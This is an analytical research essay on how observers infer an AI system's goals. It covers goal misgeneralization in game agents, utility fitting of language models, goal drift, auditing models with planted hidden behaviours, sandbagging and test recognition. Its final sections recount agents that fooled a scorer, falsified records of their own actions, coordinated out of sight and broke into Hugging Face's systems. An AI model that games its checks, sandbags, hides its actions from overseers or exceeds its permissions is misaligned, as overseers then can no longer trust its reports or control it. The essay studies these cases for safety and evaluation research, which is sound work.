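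Something other than the assigned goal may still have guided a model that gets a low score. Everitt and colleagues measure only its pursuit of the goal in its instructions, and they note that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or to finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may be indifferent to the tower, or it may be trading the tower's height against the time it spends. An experimenter could test for this trade-off by changing how many steps each measurement takes. A model that was saving time should measure more when each measurement takes fewer steps, while one that stopped after a single reading out of habit should still take only one.

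## Do trained AI systems have one stable goal or several?

A language model that balances the height of a block tower against the time spent building it might make a similar trade-off in every task, or only when stacking blocks. Most methods for inferring rewards and weights assume that an agent's goal stays the same while the observer collects data, which training doesn't guarantee.

The delivery robot fits this assumption if it weighs minutes against risk in the same way on every trip, because it then has one fixed trade-off. It could depart from the assumption in two ways. If it prioritises speed on weekdays and safety at weekends, its goals depend on context, but an observer can still learn to predict them. If it takes whichever route its map lists first, an observer would find no stable ordering of the routes in its choices.

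### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent that ran to the end always got it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

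The agent still picked up many coins because they lay in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that could not see the coin. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters, so its 59% success rate is hardly evidence that it was partly aiming for coins.

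The agent might have been aiming for the wall or simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which is consistent with simply moving right.

The agent's network also has a part called the *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin did not significantly change it. Training on a single reward therefore produced two different substitutes for it. The critic doesn't choose the actions, so an observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

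The agent's goal was stable, but it depended heavily on what varied in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. Shah and colleagues replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

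In another of Langosco's experiments, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to score as high as possible. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, so it needed only half the keys, but it still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

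### Cheese or corner?

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 networks to find cheese in mazes. The cheese always lay near the top right corner, in an area whose size differed from network to network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the network whose cheese had always been within five squares of the corner in each direction. They placed the cheese elsewhere and collected 5,239 runs in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner forked. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them. In other runs it headed for the corner, and in a few it reached neither.

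Three distances helped predict whether the network would go for the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The network was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. Using all three, Mini and colleagues predicted its choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". They concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which.

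A fixed trade-off could explain much of this. An agent that always valued the cheese and the corner equally, but discounted rewards that took longer to reach, would also give up on distant cheese. The best evidence against this explanation is the apparent effect of the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an agent that has to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, but their evidence is weak. Leaving that distance out of the analysis lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. They also repeated the analysis on 13 of the 15 networks, including this one. All 13 were less likely to go for the cheese when it was more steps away, but only nine were less likely to do so when the straight-line distance was greater.

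Mini and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity. They found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer tracked the position of the cheese. By changing just one of the layer's 32,768 values, in one of these channels, they could often steer the network to a location they chose. Subtracting the activity associated with the cheese made the network largely ignore it, and adding activity associated with the corner drew the network there. Doing both at once produced both effects.

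This resembles switching off one of the two machines in the heated room, and it suggests that separate mechanisms pull the network towards the cheese and the corner. However, subtracting the cheese activity often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the researchers may have changed what the network detected without changing its goals.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers usually study the preferences of language models by asking them questions. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

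They then gave each outcome $x$ a utility that varies from one answer to the next around an average $m_x$, with a spread of $s_x$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$p_{xy} = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}$$

Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 0.5 and a spread of 0.6, and a horse has an average of −0.5 and a spread of 0.8. The formula gives $\Phi(1)$, so the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. If utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predict its other choices, the model has something close to a single ordering of the outcomes.

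The predictions became more accurate as models grew larger. The largest models also had fewer *cycles*, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Less than 1% of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled from these models were cycles, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each preference. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

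A single ordering can fit a model's answers well without being an ordering of what the model is trying to bring about. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked models which of two American cities has more people. The answers of one recent model, Gemma 4 31B, fitted a single ordering. This reflects what the model has learned about cities and doesn't suggest that it has a goal of making them bigger. A good fit therefore doesn't by itself establish Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that language models have developed value systems of their own.

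The ordering may also belong to a *persona*, a character the model plays. Mazeika and colleagues told the model Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various politicians, and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. Since one model can produce such different utilities on request, the utilities it shows by default may be those of the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play.

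*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that predicts which tasks a model prefers, and shows that strengthening this pattern for a task changes which task the model completes. The pattern also tracks how the model's preferences change when it adopts an evil persona, and some of the information the pattern carries transfers between personas. So a model may use partly the same machinery to evaluate options in every role, even though the options it prefers depend on the role.

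### Changing the question

If a model has its own ordering of outcomes, changing only how the questions are presented shouldn't alter it. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages, reworded them, added typing errors and relabelled the options. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have since replaced, remained highly correlated across all these versions. They also changed little when the questions followed long, irrelevant records of software work.

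The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. In both orders, the model took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Treating such answers as a 50–50 split also gave utilities that predicted other choices better.

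This explanation works well for GPT-4o and the car, but may not for a model that favours one position almost everywhere. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. In the worst cases, swapping the order left the answer unchanged in fewer than 10% of pairs of prompts. Averaging over both orders would make such a model look indifferent to nearly everything, although it was responding to the format. An experimenter could check by making one option better and better, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the money. An indifferent model should choose the better option in either position once the difference in value is clear, while a model with a fixed habit would keep choosing the same position.

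Forcing a model to choose between two options can change which values it expresses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports an earlier finding that models shifted from "protective" to "personal" values when they no longer had to pick one of two answers. It therefore uses a wider range of answers. But the options still have to conflict to some degree, because a model's answers show how it weighs two values only if it sometimes has to sacrifice one for the other.

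A model's ordering can also change with the setting in which people use it. One of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues inferred this exchange rate, rather than asking the model for it, by fitting a curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to the utility of $N$ lives from each country and comparing the curves. If both countries have $a = 1$ and Japan's $b$ is higher by 2.3, then ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that the deployment context changes how models rank countries, so an exchange rate measured in one context may not hold for the same model in another.

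Some inconsistency may come from the way models answer questions, regardless of their goals. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge how much another person would pay for things. If that person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, they should be willing to pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. The models' answers broke rules like this one, and no single utility function could reproduce them. The questions were about another person's preferences, so the inconsistency doesn't show that the models had conflicting goals.

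### One noisy ordering or several?

The low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* suggests that large models have one ordering with a little noise. Chawla and colleagues tested this more strictly on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Besides the cities, the models had to compare the half-lives of isotopes, choose the funnier of two jokes, and decide which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

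If an agent has one ordering and every item is equally noisy, its choice probabilities must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*:

$$\text{if } p_{ij} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{jk} \ge \tfrac12, \quad \text{then } p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk})$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$. An agent that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that nearly all the models broke this rule on nearly all the tasks by more than chance would explain. The violations remained significant when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

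But this doesn't rule out the kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fit, because their formula lets the utilities of some outcomes vary more than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Under the formula, an agent would choose A over B 69% of the time, B over C 92% of the time and A over C only 83% of the time. This breaks the rule, even though the agent has just one ordering.

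Cycles are stronger evidence, since neither formula allows them. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such cycles arise because a model draws on several orderings, each consistent in itself. Suppose an agent picks one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random before each answer. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. Political theorists have long known that majority votes can produce cycles in this way. In most cases, Chawla and colleagues' statistical model predicted choices between new pairs at least as well with up to five orderings as with one.

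These orderings aren't necessarily goals. It took about three to explain DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations. The main one ranked Denver 41st, and two others, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked it third. Denver is actually 19th. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, but they interpret several orderings in moral questions as a plurality of values. Their statistical method can't distinguish confusion from plural values. We know the model is confused about Denver because populations have right answers, but we can't check answers to moral dilemmas this way.

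The number of orderings also varies widely between tasks. For the runaway car, Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which favoured sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. For jokes, it had about three. DeepSeek-R1 14B had nearly five for the car, but this is close to the maximum allowed, and Chawla and colleagues' method became less reliable at five when they tested it on simulated data.

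A model can therefore fail Chawla and colleagues' test and still make choices that a single ordering usually predicts. A prediction counts as correct if the model chooses the predicted option more often than the other. Most pairs are easy to predict because one option ranks far above the other, so a few cycles among closely ranked options hardly affect accuracy.

### From answers to actions

If a fitted utility represents a goal, it should help predict what a model does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund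 an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. The models could write better, since entries won 76.8% of the time when the instructions stressed the importance of doing well. The text about the sponsor could also change the win rate. When it named a harmful cause, the entry won only 40.5% of the time against one with no cause attached.

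Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence of motives that affect behaviour elsewhere. This conclusion is reasonable for effort, but a preference may guide an agent's choices without affecting how hard it tries. A translator who would rather save one endangered species than another might still translate equally well for a charity protecting either one.

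Other studies find more connection between preferences and actions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models showed stable preferences, such as for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, and these were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the donation. This is closer to an effect on effort, and suggests that Zhou and Ackerman's result may not extend beyond writing.

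A model may also show different preferences when it acts than when it answers questions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the final round of several games. No moves follow the final round, so a lack of foresight can't explain a wrong prediction. In every game, every model earned more for itself than its answers had implied, so the preference weights that fit its answers don't fit its play. The models may give their own payoff more weight in games, or the questions may elicit answers that sound generous.

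### Assigned goals under pressure

People usually tell an AI agent what to do, so its goal may last only as long as the instruction does. *Technical Report* (2025) studies goal drift in language model agents with a simulated stock market in which some stocks suit the assigned goal and others suit a competing one. An agent can drift by buying the wrong stocks, by saving money it should invest, or by doing nothing. Suppose an agent has to raise money with profitable oil shares before it turns to clean energy. If it keeps the oil shares after the first phase, it has drifted through inaction.

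*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test on newer models, which mostly kept to their assigned goal, even under adversarial pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the models often drifted in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. The amount of drift also varied with the wording of the prompt, and a model's tendency to prioritize higher-ranking instructions didn't reliably predict whether it would resist drift.

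A fixed trade-off between the two goals does not easily explain inherited drift, because the stocks on offer are worth the same whoever made the earlier trades. The model may be treating the record as evidence of what its user now wants, or it may be continuing a pattern. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by stating clearly that the earlier trades were mistakes. A model that was inferring the user's wishes from the record should then return to the assigned goal.

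*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes a more lasting preference. The study gave coding agents instructions that favoured one value over another, with arguments for the opposite in the code comments. All three models tested readily broke instructions that went against security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up those same values. A model that obeyed whatever it had read most recently would break both kinds of instruction equally often. The asymmetry suggests that the models rank these values independently of the instruction.

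The agents also tended to break their instructions more often as the session went on. The weights they gave their objectives may have shifted, or repeated security warnings may have convinced them that the risk was greater. In the second case, one fixed trade-off would explain the whole pattern, just as a delivery robot with fixed priorities might avoid a bridge after several reports of ice.

### Which pattern fits?

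The evidence supports different answers for different systems:

| Evidence | Pattern that fits best | What the fit most likely shows |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | One stable goal, moving right | A goal of the agent |
| Maze network | Context-dependent goals, or a trade-off that depends on distance | Goals of the agent, though their number is uncertain |
| Forced choices about outcomes | Roughly one ordering within a given context | A persona's preferences, with some effects of the format |
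| Answers that follow the position of the options | No stable ordering | A regularity of the question format |
| Cycles in moral choices | No single ordering | Several sets of values, or confusion |
| Answers compared with play in games | Context-dependent weights | Preferences that depend on the format or the situation |
| Coding agents with conflicting instructions | A fairly stable ranking of values beneath the assigned goal | Values of the model or of its usual persona |

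Whether a system has one fixed trade-off or goals that change with context depends partly on how an observer describes it. An observer could say that the maze network has a single goal in which cheese is worth less when it is far away in a straight line. With enough such conditions, a single goal would fit any behaviour that depends on context. The description is useful only if a few conditions, inferred from the network's behaviour in some mazes, also predict what it does in others.

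## How often do observers identify an AI system's goal correctly?

Researchers can check an inferred goal by using it to predict new behaviour or, more directly, by comparing it with a goal they already know. They can write a goal into an AI agent's instructions, or train it into the model, and then ask an observer who doesn't know the goal to identify it.

These tests measure how often the observer identifies the goal the researcher tried to give the agent. The agent may have a different goal; for example, the delivery robot's instruction, training reward and learned goal could all differ.

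### Assigned motives and morals

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play 36 characters in a text-based dungeon game. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral profiles from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Each profile pairs good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. Starace and Soule call these profiles "belief systems", but they are closer to values than to beliefs about the world.

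The dungeon contained loot, such as a heavy golden idol that a wealth-seeker should take and a speed-seeker should leave. It also contained moral dilemmas, such as a corrupt officer's offer of power in return for help with his schemes. Starace and Soule scored each action by how well it fitted the assigned character, and kept only games that scored at least 0.7 out of 1. They trained neural networks on about 7,200 games to recognise the characters, and tested the networks on 1,559 others.

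The networks identified the motivation in 98–100% of cases. The best network identified the moral profile in only 34.0% of cases, compared with 11.1% for guessing. It also identified both the motivation and the moral profile correctly in 34.0% of cases, because it almost always got the motivation right. This is 12.2 times better than guessing among 36 characters, but a factor of 4 comes from the motivation and only about 3 from the moral profile.

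The errors were unevenly spread. This table gives the percentage of each moral profile that the best network identified correctly:

| | Good | Neutral | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 35.9 | 23.2 | 41.6 |
| Neutral | 25.6 | 33.9 | 28.0 |
| Chaotic | 30.0 | 28.1 | 59.4 |

Starace and Soule think evil characters are easier to recognise because fewer motives lead to betrayal than to kindness. A lawful good agent may help a stranger out of duty, a neutral good agent out of compassion, and a "true neutral" agent (neutral on both scales) to keep things in balance. The network's answer was "true neutral" in 16% of cases, and only 23% of those answers were correct.

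More evidence helped only a little. In a later version of the dungeon, 81% of the squares tested the agent's values, up from 30%, and the networks could also see questions the agent asked about its surroundings. Together, these changes raised an older type of network's accuracy on moral profiles from 19.2% to 23.0%. Starace and Soule can't say whether the behaviour lacks the necessary information or their networks failed to find it.

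The labels used to mark observers' answers are also questionable. In one game, a warden offered an agent the chance to help him abuse prisoners. The agent had been assigned a chaotic evil character motivated by speed, but it reported the warden to higher authorities, explaining that the prisoners' sobs sounded urgent. The scoring system gave this choice 0.9 out of 1 for fitting the character. Starace and Soule suggest that the model's safety training may explain such choices. An observer who said the agent wasn't evil would be marked wrong, but might have described its behaviour better than the label did.

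The high accuracy for motivations may also depend on how one model writes. The networks' input included the text of the agent's actions and questions, and a question about how much a sceptre is worth reveals an interest in wealth. When three other models played the same characters, accuracy fell to 59–64% for motivation and 11–22% for moral profile. The networks labelled 99% of the games played by Llama 3.3-70B, a larger model from the same family, as lawful good. A judge who didn't know which model was playing found that Llama 3.3-70B played its characters as faithfully as the others, but its questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the original model. An observer with thousands of labelled games from one model may therefore still misidentify another's goals, and nobody has labelled examples of an unfamiliar system's real goals.

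### A wrong move or a wrong map?

An agent that moves the wrong way may have a different goal, or it may have a wrong map of its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to tell these apart by reading the agent's map. The agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, was told to reach a goal square on a grid described in text. The researchers trained a small network, called a *probe*, to determine from the model's internal activity whether it represented each square as a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent itself. They could then judge each move against both the true grid and the decoded one.

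In the decoded maps, the probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and its best guess at the goal's position was on average less than two steps off. Averaged over five grid sizes, about 87% of the agent's moves were the best available on the true grid, and 82.5% were the best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were not the best on the true grid, 57.9% were the best on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

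Some of the agent's wrong moves would match the decoded map by luck. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even a random move has a good chance of being right on a mistaken map. Among grids with walls, the share of wrong moves that the decoded map could explain ranged from 88.4% where walls were fewest to 37.4% in mazes with only one route to the goal. Overall, the decoded map explained fewer moves than the true grid did. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several possible positions, the decoded map explained more moves than the true grid, but this also made it easier for any move to count as correct.

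It is also uncertain whether the agent uses this map. When the researchers altered the model's activity one layer at a time, at the points in the text where the probe had read the map, its moves didn't change. They could change its moves only by altering all the layers at once, at other points in the text. A probe can therefore find information that the agent doesn't use in the form the probe reads.

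Objects on the grid could also distract the agent from its assigned goal. When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed over a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent indifferent between the routes would collect it in about half. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

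Someone who knew the agent's instructions would call taking the route with the key an error, while someone who had only watched the agent might say that it wanted keys. An experimenter could learn more by making that route longer. If the agent consistently accepted two extra steps for a key but not five, that would be evidence of a trade-off between two objectives.

### Finding what developers have hidden

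The agents in the dungeon and on the grid had no incentive to hide their goals. *Alignment auditing* is the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in AI systems, and researchers practise it on models in which they have planted such behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some were close to goals, such as steering users towards emotional attachment or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, while others were more like habits, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on.

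The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. They trained half of the models on sample conversations that showed the behaviour, and the other half on invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour. Half of the models were trained only on evasive answers, and the other half were also given confessions as examples of what not to say.

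The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the audit as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. They repeated each audit 16 times.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and records of conversations from an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
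| Chat, and a helper that put varied opening words into the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a helper that made the target write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that gave the target plain text to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and replies from the target after a change to its internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Only the last row involves access to the model's internals. The most successful auditors used only behaviour, though of a kind that ordinary users would rarely see. One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. An auditor that only chatted with the model rarely discovered this. When the helper made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then made the same claim and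 noticed the favouritism. This auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one model with this behaviour and 14 of 16 of another.

Extra evidence could also hinder auditors. Those that read Petri's records questioned the target only about a third as often as auditors that could only chat with it, and many of their questions were about ideas from the records, such as self-preservation. The change meant to promote honesty often made models report faults they didn't have.

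Tools for examining internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned only from documents and evasive answers. Among models that had also learned from examples of what not to say, the tools lowered the rate by more than three percentage points. These results depend on how well the auditor used each tool. One model's secret was that it cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A tool showed that this model was representing the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the auditor then asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable auditor might have found the secret from the same clue.

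Success also depended on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, but only 22.2% with those that had learned from conversations and from examples of what not to say. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is most like a future model with a hidden goal. They also warn that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because this kind of training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that uses this by comparing a model's weights before and after the extra training and isolating the main direction of change. A goal that emerged gradually throughout training might not produce such a recognisable change.

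An auditor can identify a model's behaviour correctly without identifying its goal. For example, an auditor may correctly report that a model encourages users to become attached to it, but the model might be pursuing their attachment or just repeating a style of conversation it learned. To tell these apart, the auditor could check whether the model tries another approach when its usual style starts to put a user off, as a model pursuing attachment should.

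### Human auditors and false alarms

Sheshadri and colleagues report that three out of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective in a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model had learned *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in ways its designers did not intend, and the researchers had trained it to conceal this. With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

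Another game involved *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared the models and another had to work out which were sandbagging. The first team could train a model to do badly unless its prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the model still had the ability. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, prompting the models and reading their replies wasn't enough to identify the sandbaggers. They consider such models an imperfect stand-in for strategic sandbagging, because a model that has only learned to respond to a password may not be underperforming for any purpose.

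This game also included normal models, so a team that suspected every model would make mistakes. AuditBench contains only models with planted behaviours, and its auditors are not penalised for making nine wrong guesses. Its success rates therefore don't show how far to trust an auditor who claims to have found a hidden goal. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 models have one. An auditor who catches 58% of them, the best rate in AuditBench, will find 29. If the same auditor wrongly flags one in ten of the other 950 models, that adds 95 false positives, and only 29 of the 124 flagged models, or 23%, will have a hidden goal.

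### When the system recognises the test

A sandbagging model with a password behaves differently depending on whether its prompt contains the password. A model that could tell tests from real use could do the same without a password, by responding to signs that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*, and some have built models with this ability in order to study it.

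A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability $p$ whenever it thinks it is in real use, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $q$ of tests, the rate of misbehaviour that testers see is

$$p_{\text{test}} = (1 - q)\,p$$

If the model passes 300 independent tests without misbehaving, the testers can be 95% confident that $p_{\text{test}}$ is below 1%. If the model never recognises a test, the same bound applies to $p$. But if it recognises 90% of tests, $p$ could be as high as 10%, and if it recognises all of them, the results place no limit on $p$. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty about $p_{\text{test}}$ but would not help the testers estimate $q$.

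Testers can compare a model's behaviour on the same task with and without signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company name. This is a better way to find $q$ than just counting how often the model mentions being tested, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention a test and behave as it would have anyway. If its behaviour changes between the two versions, the test results are a poor guide to real use, but the absence of a change doesn't rule out that the model recognised the test from some other sign.

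Even a clear change in behaviour would leave the goal uncertain. A model that behaves better under observation may be hiding a goal, or its training may have taught it to be careful when prompts look like tests. Starace and Soule similarly point out that, with their neutral characters, an agent that moderates its behaviour to avoid detection looks the same as one that really is moderate.

Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI working on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, read a paper about the tasks and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Many then looked for ways to fool the scorer. At least 20% of the agents whose records investigators later examined showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. Anyone using this as evidence of how the agents behave in ordinary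 work would have to consider how much of it was a response to the scoring.

### Attributing a motive after the fact

Hundreds of these agents later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated why in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the investigators had no assigned goal to check their conclusions against.

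The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve by permitted methods. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

Several kinds of evidence support this:

- **What the agents already had.** Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They had little need to steal answers, but they thought the scorer would reject any that they hadn't reached in the permitted way.
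- **What they told one another.** The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to mislead the scorer.
- **What they wrote to themselves.** About 1,300 records included the agents' unedited written reasoning as well as their actions.
- **When they lost interest.** One agent, a key coordinator of the earlier efforts to fool the scorer but not of the attack itself, hoped to find a link between Hugging Face's systems and its own task. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no such link.

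The last of these resembles blocking the mousehole to see whether Scheffler's cat leaves. METR is cautious about it because that agent's record ends soon afterwards and the agent may just have run out of budget.

The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had reached their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had. An observer who knew this but saw only the agents' actions might have concluded that they weren't interested in passing. Their written reasoning showed that they had a false belief about how to pass, so the attack made sense as an attempt to do so.

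Observers who use an agent's written reasoning to identify its goal need to know how reliable that reasoning is. METR found that about 7% of the agents had successfully falsified some part of the record of their actions, although all the cases it found were small experiments. The agents didn't seem interested in changing their written reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on that reasoning. Reasoning that an agent doesn't try to disguise is more informative, but it may still leave out some of what influenced the agent.

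It is harder to explain why so many agents joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included cooperating with other agents in some cases.

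Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others learn about the scorer. One with a large remaining budget hesitated but agreed under pressure from the group, reasoning that its own chance of passing was probably close to zero anyway. Another cancelled a similar experiment because it thought the idea would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%. Both decisions fit an agent that weighs its own score against the group's success, but the first also fits an agent that gives in to pressure. An experimenter could separate these explanations by making the same request, with and without group pressure, of agents whose own chances of passing ranged from near zero to near certainty. An agent weighing the two objectives should become less willing as its own chances improve.

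METR couldn't run such an experiment on the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR didn't catch it lying, but couldn't rule that out. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although METR says any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the report.

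The conclusion about the scorer is fairly well supported, because the agents' messages and reasoning are consistent with their already having the answers. Why individual agents joined is less certain, because that depends more on what the agents wrote and on how another model summarised it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances and whether specific parts of their training caused the behaviour. METR's own investigation covered neither question, so it gives little basis for predicting what the same agents would do with tasks they could solve.

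## Is there a fact about which goals an agent has?

Investigators who ask why an AI agent joined an attack usually assume it had a reason. If two explanations fit the evidence equally well, the investigators may be missing evidence, or there may be no further fact that settles which explanation is right.

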